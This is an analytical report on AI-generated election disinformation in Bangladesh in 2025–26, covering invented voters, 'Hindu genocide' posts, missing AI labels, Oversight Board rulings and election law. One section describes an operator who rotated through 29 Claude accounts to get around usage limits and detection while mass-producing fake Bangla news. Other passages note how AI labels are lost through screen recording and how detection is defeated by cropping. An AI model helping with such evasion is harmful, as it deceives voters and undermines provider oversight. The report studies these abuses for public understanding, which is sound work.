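Hardly any victims went to the police. The EU observers knew of only one activist who had filed a complaint over digital harassment, and noted that most of the women candidates who faced gendered abuse online seemed to have spoken about it only to the media. They blamed low trust in the police's ability to investigate. Few people knew that digital harassment was an offence, and officers lacked procedures and training for such cases.

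The interviews by Sultana and colleagues suggest more personal reasons. One woman said police officers look at a victim "like it's your fault" and ask why she put her photographs online. Riya wanted legal help but doubted the police could find the culprits. She also feared that a complaint would attract the press and provoke retaliation. The researchers spoke to few women and did not set out to interview candidates, so their findings offer likely explanations but do not show how common each one is.

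New Kerala's *Women in Bangladesh Face Growing Wave of Digital Violence* reports similar results from a larger survey in 2024, in which 89 per cent of women social media users had experienced online violence and nearly 75 per cent did not report it because of stigma. Yet 60,808 women had approached the authorities about cybercrime by September 2024. Candidates had another reason not to complain, because the 20-day official campaign was too short for most investigations but long enough for a complaint to make the picture a campaign issue.

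## False claims about Hindus and the question of foreign origin

Hindus, who make up just under 8 per cent of Bangladesh's population, appeared in two kinds of false content. Invented Hindus said on Bangladeshi Facebook pages that they would vote for Jamaat, while X accounts, most of them based in India, claimed that Bangladesh's Hindus were victims of a genocide. The best-documented AI videos came from inside Bangladesh, although the volume of genocide posts encouraged the view that the election's disinformation was largely foreign.

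### Invented Hindus for and against Jamaat

On 8 January Uttarbanga Television posted a video of a supposed Hindu man who says "we Hindus" will vote for the scales and urges viewers to reject the BNP. Rabbi reports that the video passed 1.6 million views and drew many supportive comments. Dismislab found the same kinds of visual faults in it as in the page's other clips.

Unlike the fruit seller on the same page, this man claimed to speak for a whole community. The clip may have been aimed at Muslims as much as at Hindus. A Muslim voter who liked Jamaat's promises but worried about how it would treat minorities could find the man reassuring.

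Other invented Hindus gave the opposite message. In one AI-generated video, a woman says that Hindus have been told to vote for Jamaat or be exiled to India. The Star's *'Flood' of disinformation ahead of Bangladesh election* (2026), a reprint of an AFP report, describes the clip but does not say who posted it or how many people watched it. In the video that AFP traced to a Facebook page in January, the supposed Hindu appeals for India's help.

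The woman's story could turn voters against Jamaat, but it could also frighten Hindus into staying at home. The EU Election Observation Mission found that religious and ethnic minorities already feared a repeat of the attacks on them and their places of worship that followed the 2024 uprising. Broadcasters gave their safety no substantive coverage during the campaign, so Hindus worried about voting had little reliable reporting to check such a clip against. The feared attacks did not happen, and nobody has published evidence of how the videos affected Hindu turnout. Both Hindus who won seats stood for the BNP, but two results are little evidence of how Hindus voted.

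### The "Hindu genocide" posts

The genocide claim grew out of real violence. After Hasina fell on 5 August 2024, Bangladesh had no government for several days, and attackers killed, looted and burned in parts of the country. Some targeted the homes and businesses of religious minorities. According to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, Hindu nationalist groups online presented politically motivated attacks on Hindus as religious. The crowds also targeted Muslim leaders of the Awami League.

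The exaggeration began almost at once. On 6 August an Indian X profile named Akshit Singh claimed that militants had killed more than 10,000 Hindus. Rumor Scanner's *From ‘Hindu Persecution’ to ‘Muslim Eradication’* (2026) reports that fact-checkers at the time found no deaths from religiously motivated attacks.

The Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a think tank in the United States, produced the largest count of such posts. It tracked more than 700,000 posts on X claiming a "Hindu genocide", from more than 170,000 accounts, between August 2024 and January 2026. Its head, Raqib Naik, told AFP that over 90 per cent of the content originated in India and the rest came from associated Hindu nationalist networks in Britain, the United States and Canada.

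Naik called this "coordinated Indian disinformation", but the totals alone do not show coordination. They average about four posts per account over 18 months, as one would expect if many people had joined in occasionally. A small core of busy accounts may have supplied the material that the others repeated, but showing that would require other evidence, such as identical wording posted within minutes of each other.

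Neither AFP nor the centre's own website, which carries an extract from France 24's *Flood of disinformation ahead of Bangladesh election* (2026), explains how the centre located the accounts. Researchers rarely know where an X user is and have to infer it. Rumor Scanner relied on what users said about themselves. It identified 50 accounts that posted communal propaganda about Bangladesh between 5 and 13 August 2024, and about 72 per cent of them said they were based in India. Some of the others may have been in India without saying so, and a few users may have lied. GNET cites the monitoring tool Brandwatch, which also found that most accounts spreading such claims were in India. Three separate efforts thus placed most of the accounts in India, but outsiders can't check the method behind the 90 per cent figure.

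It is also unknown how many of the 700,000 posts contained AI-generated material, because the centre's published figures do not count such posts separately. Rumor Scanner's smaller sample suggests that, at least in the first days, the campaign hardly needed AI. Four in five of its cases used video. Nearly 30 per cent of those videos were old clips of unrelated events, and the rest showed real events after Hasina's fall with false explanations. By January 2026 AI video was much better and cheaper, so the proportion of AI-generated material may have changed.

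AFP's fact-checkers documented hundreds of AI-generated videos, but they found them on YouTube, Facebook, TikTok and Instagram, not on X. The first debunked fake that AFP's report lists, the video of the woman with one arm, came from Uttarbanga Television, whose listed administrators were all in Bangladesh. Readers could easily conclude that the video was Indian, because the list directly follows Naik's statement about India. The report gives no origin for another AI video on the list, in which supposed Bangladeshis praise Hasina.

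### Police figures and India's reply

Bangladeshi police recorded 645 incidents involving members of minority groups in 2025 and classified only 12 per cent of them, fewer than 80, as having a sectarian motive. These figures are far from evidence of a genocide, but they are also a poor measure of how safe Hindus were. The police decided what counted as sectarian, and a gang that seizes a Hindu family's land may choose that family because it expects nobody to defend them, even if the police record the case as a property dispute. The figures also leave out August 2024, when the worst of the violence occurred.

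India's foreign ministry disputed that the crimes were isolated, saying it had recorded a "disturbing pattern of recurring attacks on minorities" by "extremists in Bangladesh". It also said India had consistently supported free, fair, inclusive and credible elections there. In the statements AFP quotes, the ministry did not address the posts on X.

AFP reported that there was no evidence that the Indian government had organised the posts. This doesn't rule out informal encouragement by officials or party workers, but users could have had their own reasons to post. Many presumably believed what they shared, and some may have profited from it. The Quint, an Indian news site, examined an account with nearly 93,000 followers that had posted false claims about attacks on Hindus. It noted that the account's verified status could give the owner a financial reason to post whatever attracted engagement.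 The Quint also recognised several accounts that had made false communal claims before.

The audience for these posts was probably more Indian than Bangladeshi. Tech Global Institute, a technology policy non-profit, analysed a random sample of 100 from 1,000 X posts about Bangladesh published between late July and late November 2024. The Daily Star's *Disinformation targets right-wing audiences, Indians* reports that the accounts targeted audiences inside and outside India with stories that suited the Indian nationalist right. These stories were unlikely to persuade Bangladeshi voters.

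Hostility in India could still affect Bangladesh. AFP describes an online outcry in India over the only Bangladeshi cricketer in the Indian Premier League. His club cancelled his contract, and the dispute grew until Bangladesh withdrew from the T20 World Cup, held in India the same month as the election. AFP does not say that the genocide posts caused the outcry, but the episode shows how quickly online anger about Bangladesh could have effects offline.

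### The "Protect Our Sisters" groups

Hindus were the target of organised hatred on Bangladeshi Facebook, although claims of genocide were false. The EU observers found more than 100 Facebook groups called "Protect Our Sisters", covering nearly every district, that shared identical content. The posts used invented stories to portray Hindu and Christian men as sexual predators and called for "retaliation" to protect Muslim women. Some published people's private details, putting particular men and families in danger. Facebook did not remove the groups.

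The observers classified about 95 per cent of the posts as hate speech. They collected these 170 posts by hand, fewer than two per group, from groups they had chosen to watch because of their reputation for hateful content. The percentage therefore describes the groups' worst material well but can't show how common such material was on Facebook as a whole. Of the 170 posts, 163 targeted Hindus and 110 targeted women, and many targeted both. The observers do not mention AI in connection with the groups, and people can write accusations of rape without it.

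Some of the hatred took the form of jokes. Toma describes a photograph of a boy in central Dhaka with posters that invited people to ask their grandfathers what they had done in Noakhali, a district where Muslim mobs killed Hindus in 1946. One poster spelled out the abbreviation "TMD" as the harmless-sounding "Total Misti Distribution" (misti are sweets). Commenters were blunter, and one wrote that Hindus should be caught "one by one". Coded phrases like those on the posters are difficult to moderate automatically because the software has to recognise both the history and the slang.

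Indian accounts also commented on another of these memes, and one user replied that the riots in Bihar, India, had been worse. An Indian user looking for evidence that Bangladeshis wanted to kill Hindus could find real examples in the comments, while a Bangladeshi who saw the claim of 10,000 dead had good reason to dismiss Indian complaints as lies, even the accurate ones.

### How much came from abroad?

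AFP's report opens with a warning that much of the disinformation threatening voters' choice originated in India. The EU observers seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. According to Sylhet Mirror's *EU Observation Mission*, they found that some deceptive accounts originated abroad but most "appeared to be domestically coordinated".

The word "most" is stronger than the wording in the observers' own summaries. The EU Election Observation Mission's preliminary statement described influencers and deceptive media accounts, "including some from outside Bangladesh", as the main spreaders of disinformation on Facebook and TikTok. The executive summary of its final report uses almost the same words and gives no proportion. Still, "some" most naturally implies that the majority were domestic, which fits what investigators learned about individual pages.

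The two findings are compatible because they concern different material. The think tank searched X for posts on a single subject. The EU observers followed about 900 Facebook pages, nearly 300 TikTok accounts and only 60 X accounts. The X accounts belonged to Bangladeshi parties, institutions and news media, so they would not have included an Indian user posting about genocide. The observers also chose the Facebook pages and TikTok accounts to represent Bangladesh's own politics, so most of the deceptive ones were likely to be domestic.

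The think tank's count also covers a different period, the 18 months from Hasina's fall to January 2026, whereas the official campaign that the observers monitored began on 22 January. Many of the genocide posts may date from months when Bangladesh had no election scheduled, so the count gives little support to AFP's broader statement about disinformation in the campaign.

A case that Rumor Scanner later found shows how much the origin of false claims depends on the platform and the subject. In May 2026, after violence followed state elections in India, Bangladeshi accounts spread nearly 80 per cent of the communal propaganda that it identified in the first three weeks of the month. One claim was that Hindu extremists had killed 487 Muslims in 72 hours. Reports put the number of deaths between 4 and 13 May at 13 or more, and only one of the dead was Muslim. All 28 false items about the violence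 that Rumor Scanner linked to Bangladeshi profiles circulated on Facebook, and only two appeared on X. Thirteen of the items reused old material, and at least five showed staged scenes. Sayeed Al-Zaman, who teaches journalism at Jahangirnagar University, described the propaganda as "digital retaliation".

"From abroad" also covers people with very different interests. Counting by location would group the two expatriate influencers who had attacked Prothom Alo and The Daily Star with a Hindu nationalist in Delhi, although the influencers were hostile to India and were addressing Bangladeshis about Bangladeshi politics. When interim leader Muhammad Yunus asked the UN human rights chief for help in January, he said the misinformation came from both foreign media and local sources.

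### The fake-news operation in Gaibandha

A case that became public seven months after the vote shows that content can suit Indian interests without coming from India. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an automated operation that produced false news in Bangla to promote the Awami League. Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, traced it to one person in Gaibandha, a district in northern Bangladesh, who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to get around usage limits and avoid detection.

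The operator had written a program called "fake_news_3.py" that sent requests directly to Claude. Each run produced 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 image descriptions. Claude could not generate pictures, so the operator probably passed the descriptions to another company's model. The material then went through shared cloud folders and became audio and video. A second program uploaded the videos to YouTube, scheduling them up to a month ahead. The operator also meant to supply a continuous cycle of livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok.

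Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image descriptions, equivalent to about 100 runs of the program. The stories accused the BNP, Jamaat, the student leaders and the interim government of being foreign agents or of wanting Taliban-style rule. The intended audience was rural Awami League supporters who could not read well, and the operator wanted the stories "hot and aggressive" and simple enough for villagers. Spoken news suited that audience better than a photocard would have.

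The case is unusual in having direct evidence of intent. Anthropic could see the operator's instructions and notes, one of which read "no one knows the news is fake". However, outsiders can't examine those records.

Some of the stories matched Indian geopolitical interests, but Anthropic found no evidence that any state had directed or paid for them, and no proof that the Awami League was involved. A single supporter with some programming skill could have run the operation, much as Jamaat supporters appear to have created fictional voters on their own.

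It is unknown how many people watched the videos. Anthropic found videos matching the operation's output on several Bangladesh-focused channels and profiles across all three platforms, but could not trace all of the output to specific channels. It gives no view counts and found no evidence that the content reached a wider audience. It placed the operation in the third of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which researchers use to rate how far an influence operation has spread. The operation received this rating because its videos appeared on several platforms, so the rating does not indicate a large audience.

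Anthropic does not date the operation either, saying only that its report covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Dhaka newspaper Manab Zamin reported in September that the operator had used the 29 accounts over about 16 months, a figure that the case study on Anthropic's website does not include. If that figure is right, and the operator continued until Anthropic closed the accounts, the work began between about August 2024 and April 2025, well before the vote. The choice of targets also suggests that it began before the vote, since there was little reason to attack the interim government once an elected one had replaced it.

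It is less certain that the operation was still running during the campaign. If Anthropic closed the accounts in early December 2025, the operator lost access to Claude around the time the election date was announced. Videos already queued on YouTube could still have kept appearing for another month.

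## Missing AI labels on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok

In January 2026 Facebook, YouTube and TikTok required people who uploaded realistic AI-generated video to say so, but most of the AI videos that Dismislab checked in the first half of that month had no label. Islam and Abrar examined about 800 uploads from accounts that regularly posted such material and found labels on roughly 240. Nearly all of the labelled uploads were on Facebook, and people who used Facebook on a computer could not see the labels.

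### What the rules required

Meta's labelling rules are easiest to understand from the decisions of the Oversight Board, which the company set up to hear appeals about posts on its platforms. The board's decisions on individual posts bind Meta, but its policy recommendations do not. In March 2026, the board ruled on a fake video of the Israeli city of Haifa in ruins, which a Facebook page had posted during the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran. The board summarises the case in *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*.

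According to the Oversight Board's full decision, users must disclose when they post "photorealistic video or realistic-sounding audio that was digitally created or altered". The rule covers supportive videos as well as attacks, so Uttarbanga Television's video of a fruit seller needed a label whether or not anything he said was false. Meta may penalise people who don't disclose, and the board asked the company to publish what the penalties are and when they apply.

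Meta uses three labels. "AI Info" is the standard one. "High Risk" is for digitally made or altered content that creates a particularly high risk of seriously deceiving the public on an important matter, and "High Risk AI" is for such content when it shows reliable signs of AI. Only Meta's policy staff can attach the two high-risk labels, and only after a person has reviewed the post.

None of the three labels makes Facebook show a video to fewer people, although someone who tries to reshare a labelled post may see a pop-up notice. But outside the United States, a rating of "false" or "altered" from one of Meta's partner fact-checkers can reduce a post's distribution.

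Islam and Abrar write that YouTube's guidelines also require creators to disclose synthetic content, with more prominent labels for sensitive subjects such as elections. They describe TikTok's stated policy as strict. TikTok asks uploaders to label realistic AI-generated scenes, which would include most scenes with invented voters.

### How a label gets onto a video

The simplest way to label an AI-generated video is for the uploader to declare it when posting. This works with any video generator, but the uploader may have the most to gain from not declaring it. The declaration is also attached to the post, not the video file, so if someone downloads a labelled clip and uploads it again, the platform treats it as a new post. The second uploader may not even know that AI made the clip. Bangladeshi party supporters had been reposting their rivals' clips in this way since June 2025.

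A platform can also look for information that the AI generator put in the file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for recording a file's origin in its metadata, the descriptive data stored with the picture and sound. A platform that reads this record can add a label without asking the uploader. But a screen recording creates a new file without the record, and many editing programs and messaging apps remove the record when they save a copy. People who make videos of invented voters usually join several short clips and add a page's logo, so the metadata may be gone before the first upload.

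An invisible watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the picture and sound. Fact-checkers found Google's watermark, SynthID, in clips from Uttarbanga Television. A platform still has to check for the watermark, and each AI company may use a different one. YouTube was unusually well placed to check for SynthID because Google owns YouTube and also makes Veo 3, which generated many of the Bangladeshi clips. Islam and Abrar do not say how many of the YouTube videos came from Veo 3, so it is unclear how many labels such a check would have added.

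The last method is a classifier, the same kind of software fact-checkers use to detect AI content. It works even if neither the uploader nor the generator marks a video as AI-made, but cropping and repeated compression can defeat it, and it would wrongly label many genuine videos as AI.

Facebook routinely applied AI labels to videos only when uploaders declared that they had used AI. The Oversight Board's *Identify and Label AI-Manipulated Audio and Video At-Scale* reports that Meta could automatically identify and label still images but not video or audio. Without a declaration, a video could get a label only if someone referred it to Meta's policy staff, which the board says happens infrequently. The board was also concerned by reports that Meta applied the C2PA standard inconsistently, even to content from its own AI tools.

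Meta says in *Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi Kurdistan* (2025) that after attaching a high-risk label, it now also labels identical copies, unless the person sharing one is condemning or debunking it. This should catch a clip that someone downloads and reposts unchanged, but it might miss a cropped copy or one with a new logo. The matching also can't begin until staff have labelled the first version.

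### Dismislab's audit of 1 to 15 January

Islam and Abrar found 21 Facebook pages and profiles through daily monitoring, collected every video these accounts posted from 1 to 15 January, and picked out the ones made with AI. Seven of the pages posted the same videos on YouTube and two on TikTok, so the researchers checked those accounts too. Prothom Alo's *Unlabelled AI videos fuel confusion ahead of polls* covered the results on 1 February, a day after Dismislab published them and 11 days before the vote.

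| Platform | Accounts | AI videos | Videos without a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 21 | 576 | 60% (about 346) |
| YouTube | 7 | 181 | 94.48% (171) |
| TikTok | 2 | 50 | 100% (50) |
| All three | 30 | 807 | about 70% (about 567) |

The combined figure of 70 per cent covers only these accounts, not all AI content in Bangladesh. It mostly reflects Facebook, which supplied 71 per cent of the uploads, and counts a video again each time it appears on another platform. One administrator ran three of the pages, so that person's habits could noticeably change the result. The TikTok figure comes from only two accounts. Islam and Abrar sorted the videos into election campaigning, general political promotion and other types, so some of the 807 may have had little to do with the election.

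The true share of unlabelled videos was probably higher than 70 per cent. A label makes an AI video easy to recognise, so any the researchers missed were more likely to be unlabelled. They also chose accounts that posted AI videos regularly, which left out people who reposted a single convincing clip and would have been less likely to label it as AI-generated.

If Meta could not label video automatically, the people running these pages must have declared the use of AI in the audit's labelled videos, about 230 in all, except for any that Meta's staff labelled. That does not look like a consistent effort to hide the use of AI. Some pages had a label on one AI video and none on the next, which suggests that their administrators were careless or saw no consequence either way.

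In one unlabelled video, posted on 4 January, an old man in a busy market says he will vote for the BNP because its family, agriculture and health cards would spare him from working as a day labourer. In another, posted the next day, a woman says she prefers Jamaat because its scales stand for justice. Viewers thanked the man as "uncle" and blessed the woman as "little sister". Islam and Abrar took such comments as a sign that people believed the speakers were real, though a party supporter might write the same thing under a video they knew was fake.

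### Labels that only the main Facebook app displayed

When a Facebook video had an "AI info" label, Islam and Abrar could see it only in the main Facebook app. The label was missing on a computer and in Facebook Lite, a smaller version of the app for cheap phones and slow connections, so all 576 videos were unlabelled for Lite users.

It is not known how many of Bangladesh's Facebook users rely on Lite, or why the label was missing. Meta may simply not have built the feature into every version. But the people affected would include many with older phones and poor connections, who may also find it harder to look up a fact-check.

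An investigation by Mozilla and AI Forensics, which Islam and Abrar cite, found that TikTok Lite lacked the labels that the full app put on AI-generated content, misinformation and videos of dangerous acts.

The missing labels also complicate comparisons over time. Toma found no AI labels on the 70 videos in her feed in June 2025, while about 40 per cent of the Facebook videos had one in January. Page owners may have become more willing to declare their videos, but if the fault already existed in June, it would have hidden any labels from a person browsing on a computer.

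### What the companies did for the election

Of the three companies, only TikTok had a formal agreement with the Election Commission, according to the EU Election Observation Mission. TikTok also put an Election Information Centre in its app. Google, YouTube's owner, offered no support specific to Bangladesh and had no partnership with the country's fact-checkers.

Meta had no dedicated election centre. It responded to regular takedown orders and worked with only three fact-checking organisations. The observers considered this the most serious gap because so many Bangladeshis use Facebook. The 21 pages in Dismislab's audit alone posted about 38 AI videos a day, and fact-checkers also had to check forged photocards, old footage and false text posts.

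TikTok had the most extensive formal arrangements for the election, but none of the 50 TikTok videos in the audit had an AI label. The videos came from two accounts, which are too few to judge the whole platform. An information centre helps people who look for reliable information about the election, but someone watching an AI-generated shopkeeper in their feed has no particular reason to open it.

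Neither Islam and Abrar nor the EU observers quote a reply from Meta, Google or TikTok. Bangladeshi law did not oblige the platforms to act on such content, so they did not have to explain themselves to the Election Commission. But Meta has had to explain to the Oversight Board why it left political fakes in other countries unlabelled.

### The Oversight Board's rulings on Meta

Several of the board's recent cases on political AI content involve similar videos, though none concerns Bangladesh. The case from Iraqi Kurdistan concerned an audio clip in which two leaders of one party appear to discuss rigging a parliamentary election. A news outlet with reported links to a rival party had posted it before the vote. Meta labelled some copies as possibly manipulated but left others unlabelled to avoid mistakes. In June 2025 the board decided that every copy needed the label, which led Meta to extend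 high-risk labels to identical copies.

In November 2025 Meta's Oversight Board considered genuine protest footage to which someone had added chants supporting the former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte. Meta's systems had flagged the video for fact-checkers, who had too many posts to review and never reached it. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook* reports that the board let the video stay online but said it should have had a high-risk label.

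The Haifa video is the closest parallel to Uttarbanga Television. A page with 161,000 followers that claimed to be a news source posted the video, which received more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it nine times, but no one at Meta reviewed it. A classifier sent it to fact-checkers, who never rated it. Meta told the board that the video did not need a label, but the board said it should have had the "High Risk AI" label.

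Meta eventually removed the Haifa page and all its posts after the board asked who was behind it. Meta investigated and disabled three administrators' accounts for offences that included misrepresenting their identity and manipulating engagement, not for failing to declare AI. The board argued that acting earlier on this behaviour could have prevented the harm. Investigating Uttarbanga Television's operators might have been quicker than judging dozens of invented voters one by one, but there is no public evidence that they broke the same rules.

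Meta had a high threshold for labelling AI-generated videos, as a case from Hungary shows. In November 2025, an eight-second clip, apparently made with AI, showed the politician Péter Magyar ranting about automated campaign calls. It drew more than 100,000 views and 209 users reported it, but Meta left it unlabelled. According to the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video of Hungarian Politician* (2026), Meta said the video would not have merited a label because it was posted "well in advance" of the April election, which was about five months away, and seemed to be a joke.

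By that reasoning, the invented voters of June 2025 would not have qualified for a high-risk label either, because they appeared eight months before Bangladesh voted. The video of the woman with one arm was a much stronger candidate because it appeared about a month before the vote, contained a serious accusation and did not look like a joke. Even so, Meta's policy staff would have considered labeling it only if someone had referred it to them.

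EFCSN (2026), a network of European fact-checking organisations, argued in a comment on the Magyar case that Meta's threshold for a label is too high. It wants a label on any content that poses a reasonable risk of misleading a significant part of the public. This would cover many more videos of invented voters, but Meta would need far more reviewers or a reliable way to detect AI video automatically.

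The Oversight Board took a similar view in September 2026, when it ruled on an AI video that appeared to show a Labour councillor in Scotland making inflammatory remarks about refugees. The councillor had reported the video herself, but no one at Meta reviewed it. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026), Meta again says that the video seemed intended as comedy and needed no label. In its ruling of the same name, the board ordered Meta to remove the video as hate speech.

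A majority of the board added that, without the hate speech, the video should have stayed up with a "High Risk AI" label. Some members thought "AI Info" would have been enough. Others would have removed it, partly because Meta applies so few AI labels. The majority wanted Meta to use high-risk labels in more situations, limit the spread of deceptive AI content, increase penalties for accounts that repeatedly share it, and publish more data on its labeling.

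The Oversight Board made nine recommendations in this case and another it decided the same day, and gave Meta 60 days to respond (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). It called Meta's deepfake rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate".

Stricter enforcement also carries risks during an election. In a statement of 20 October, the Oversight Board (2026) criticised Meta for wrongly acting against an account of the American protest movement No Kings and for restricting the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. A mistaken label does less damage than a mistaken removal because people can still see the post. The board also complained that Meta publishes no figures showing how well its election enforcement works. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell how many Bangladeshi videos Meta's staff reviewed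 or gave a high-risk label.

### Would labels have helped?

An AI label is most useful against an invented voter because it corrects the main deception, that the speaker is a real person. The old man in the market is persuasive because he appears to be a poor labourer who has thought about his vote. Viewers who know that software generated him can judge his words as only a campaign message.

A label is less useful when the falsehood is in what the video claims. Islam and Abrar mention AI videos that falsely accused the BNP politician Mirza Abbas of involvement in Osman Hadi's murder. Others claimed that Tasnim Jara had left the NCP to join the BNP, when she was standing as an independent. Viewers who saw an "AI Info" label would learn that the pictures were synthetic, but not that the claims were false. People also use AI to illustrate true stories, so a viewer could reasonably accept the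 label and still believe the claims.

Experiments give little reason to expect labels to have a large effect. The AI note in Wack and Parry's South African study made no significant difference, though it might have mattered more to viewers who did not already suspect AI. The Amsterdam experiment is more discouraging because the deepfakes damaged politicians even among people who doubted the deepfakes.

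Both results concern what people thought of a movement or a politician. Labels could also affect whether people share a video, which may matter more on Facebook. If Meta had labelled the video of the woman with one arm, its system could have shown some people a pop-up before they shared it. The Oversight Board says this may reduce a post's reach but does not estimate by how much.

Because Facebook labels only some AI videos, people who know about the labels could take a missing label as a sign that a video is real. They would have been wrong about 346 Facebook videos in Dismislab's two-week sample, some of them on pages where other AI videos had labels.

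The best argument for labels is speed. The first viewer sees a label that the uploader adds, whereas a fact-check may arrive after hundreds of thousands of people have watched. A label that depends on Meta's staff loses this advantage. The staff examined the Haifa video only after the board had taken up the case, and decided that a label would come too late to be useful.

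## The legal ban on deceptive AI content and how it was enforced

Under Bangladeshi law, people who made and shared deceptive AI videos risked fines and prison, but Facebook, YouTube and TikTok did not have to label or remove the videos. Two measures introduced in November 2025 mention AI by name: Article 73A, which the interim government added to the Representation of the People Order, the main election law, and the Election Commission's new code of conduct for parties and candidates.

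The code appeared in the official gazette on 10 November, according to UNB's *official gazette of Election code of conduct*. Bonik Barta's *Election spending capped at BDT 10 per voter* dates the amendment to the Order to 3 November, while the EU Election Observation Mission dates it to 25 November. The earlier date is more likely, because Rahman (2025) was already quoting Article 73A on 16 November in *How misinformation threatens next election*.

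### What the rules prohibited

The table breaks down Article 73A, as Rahman quotes it, and the code's two clauses on AI, as Islam and Abrar translate them.

| | Article 73A | Clause 16(b) of the code | Clause 16(g) of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Anyone | Names nobody, but the code is for parties and candidates | Parties, candidates and people acting on a candidate's behalf |
| Content or conduct | Creating or sharing false or misleading content, AI-generated or not; using bots, fake accounts or synthetic media to spread false information against opposing candidates, parties or the commission | Using AI in any election matter | Creating or sharing false, misleading, biased, hateful, obscene, indecent or defamatory content, AI-generated or not |
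| Knowledge or intent | Acting knowingly, with intent to harm a candidate's reputation, influence the result or impair the election's integrity | Dishonest intent | Intent to mislead voters or damage someone's reputation |
| Penalty | The penalty for a "corrupt practice" | Up to six months in prison, a fine or both | Up to six months in prison, a fine or both |

Article 73A applies only from the formal notice of an election until the results appear in the gazette, which in this case meant roughly 11 December 2025 to 13 February 2026. It therefore did not cover the posting of the first invented voters in June 2025, or of the fake speech by Khaleda Zia and the invented police officer's "survey" on 7 December. Anyone who knowingly shared either of the December posts after the notice could still have committed an offence.

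Article 73A refers to Article 73 for the penalty, which has long been two to seven years in prison and a fine for corrupt practices. Rahman gives a maximum of six years in prison and a fine of 150,000 taka (about 1,050 euros), probably by confusing the article with the code. In September 2025, The Daily Ittefaq reported a proposal to punish breaches of the code with up to six months in prison and the same fine.

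Prothom Alo and DigiBanglaTech's *AI, Misinformation and the Ballot* (2026) also mixed up the two sets of rules. Both attribute to the Order a list of banned content, including "biased" and "obscene" material, that matches clause 16(g) of the code. A reader could wrongly conclude that someone risked years in prison for a video that was merely biased.

According to the EU Election Observation Mission, the High Court can also void a winner's election if the winner committed a corrupt practice or if someone else did so with the winner's knowledge or connivance. The challenger does not have to prove that the practice changed the result. But only another candidate in the same constituency can bring the case, and that candidate would have to link the winner to what is often an anonymous Facebook page.

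English versions of clause 16(g) differ on who it covers. Islam and Abrar's version refers to a person acting on behalf of a candidate, while UNB's *EC to fight misuse of AI* refers to a "supporter". Many of the videos of invented voters seem to have come from supporters acting on their own, so the code may have covered most of the people making such videos under UNB's wording but hardly any under Islam and Abrar's.

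The code's other online rules were aimed mainly at official campaigns. Candidates had to register their social media accounts with the commission and report what they spent online. The EU observers found that official pages mostly promoted their own side and left the attacks to unofficial accounts. Sumon Rahman, the media studies professor and founder of FactWatch, had told Dhaka Stream in August 2025 that many people would campaign alongside those officially in charge and would be "hard to tackle".

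### Was it illegal to campaign with AI?

Islam and Abrar write that using AI in political campaigns "is not prohibited". The EU Election Observation Mission writes that AI was used to imitate grassroots support on a large scale, "although prohibited by law".

Both statements can be true, because Islam and Abrar are writing about AI as a technology, while the EU observers are writing about its use to imitate real supporters. A party could legally use AI to design a banner or animate its election symbol. The observers' own summary of Article 73A limits the ban to false or misleading content meant to cause harm, so they can't have meant that every AI-generated campaign video was illegal.

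The commission had sent a mixed message about this. At a briefing on 3 September 2025, Election Commissioner Abul Fazal Md Sanaullah said that the use of AI was "discouraged", and BSS repeated this in its headline, *EC discourages use of social media, AI in polls* (2025). But the rule he then described only barred people from using AI or social media to break the code.

It remained unclear whether an invented voter who only expresses an opinion counts as false content. Md. Ruhul Amin Mollick, the commission's spokesman, told Islam and Abrar that "dishonest intent" mainly means spreading false information, and that criticism is acceptable if it contains no fabricated claims. When an invented rickshaw puller says he likes Jamaat, the only claim anyone can check is the implied one that he is a real person.

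Jyotirmoy Barua, a Supreme Court lawyer, said that the law was not clear enough and that AI content should have to carry a disclaimer. At the end of January, he thought the commission still had time to order this for the rest of the campaign. Officials would then have had to establish only that a video was made with AI and had no label, without deciding whether an opinion can be false.

### How the rules apply to four examples

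Suppose an unpaid Jamaat supporter generates a video of a fruit seller saying he will vote for the scales, and posts it in January as a street interview. The supporter knows the man doesn't exist and wants to win votes for Jamaat. Article 73A applies to anyone, so it would cover this video if a court accepted that inventing the speaker makes it misleading. The code is a weaker basis for a case. If clause 16(g) covers only people acting for a candidate, it would not apply to a supporter working alone. An official who followed Mollick's explanation might also find no fabricated claim in the video.

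A video in which an AI-generated woman says that BNP leaders took a bribe from her is a clearer breach, because Article 73A specifically covers synthetic media that spreads false information against a party. The maker might argue that some local leader really does take bribes. A prosecutor could answer that this woman never paid one, but would have a stronger case with evidence that the accusation itself is false. People who shared the video because they believed it would not be guilty under Article 73A, which requires them to act knowingly. For the same reason, many of the people who shared Uttarbanga Television's video of the woman with one arm, which had 21,000 shares, are probably not guilty.

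An AI-generated monkey asking for votes deceives nobody, so neither Article 73A nor clause 16(b) should apply. Clause 16(g) also bans "biased" content, which could describe almost any campaign advertisement, but only when the person posting it intends to mislead voters or damage a reputation. Posting the monkey's appeal before 22 January may still have broken the ban on early campaigning, which is not specific to AI.

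An AI image with a label is the hardest of the four to generalise about, because none of the three provisions mentions labels. A labelled picture of a candidate surrounded by cheering farmers is probably lawful, because the label is good evidence that whoever posted it did not mean to deceive, even though people using Facebook Lite could not see the label. A labelled picture of the same candidate accepting a bag of cash could still be intended to damage his reputation, and clause 16(g) would then cover it as defamatory content.

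In three of these examples, the outcome depends on what the maker knew or wanted, so an investigator would first have to identify the maker.

### Official action before and after 19 January

Prothom Alo wrote on 19 January 2026 that no action against anyone had been reported. On 7 August 2025, Sanaullah had announced that the commission had formed a committee on disinformation but gave no details, Dhaka Stream reported. In mid-November, Rahman wrote that the commission was drafting a framework for finding fake content and holding online campaigners accountable, and that officials had proposed committees in each district to track misinformation.

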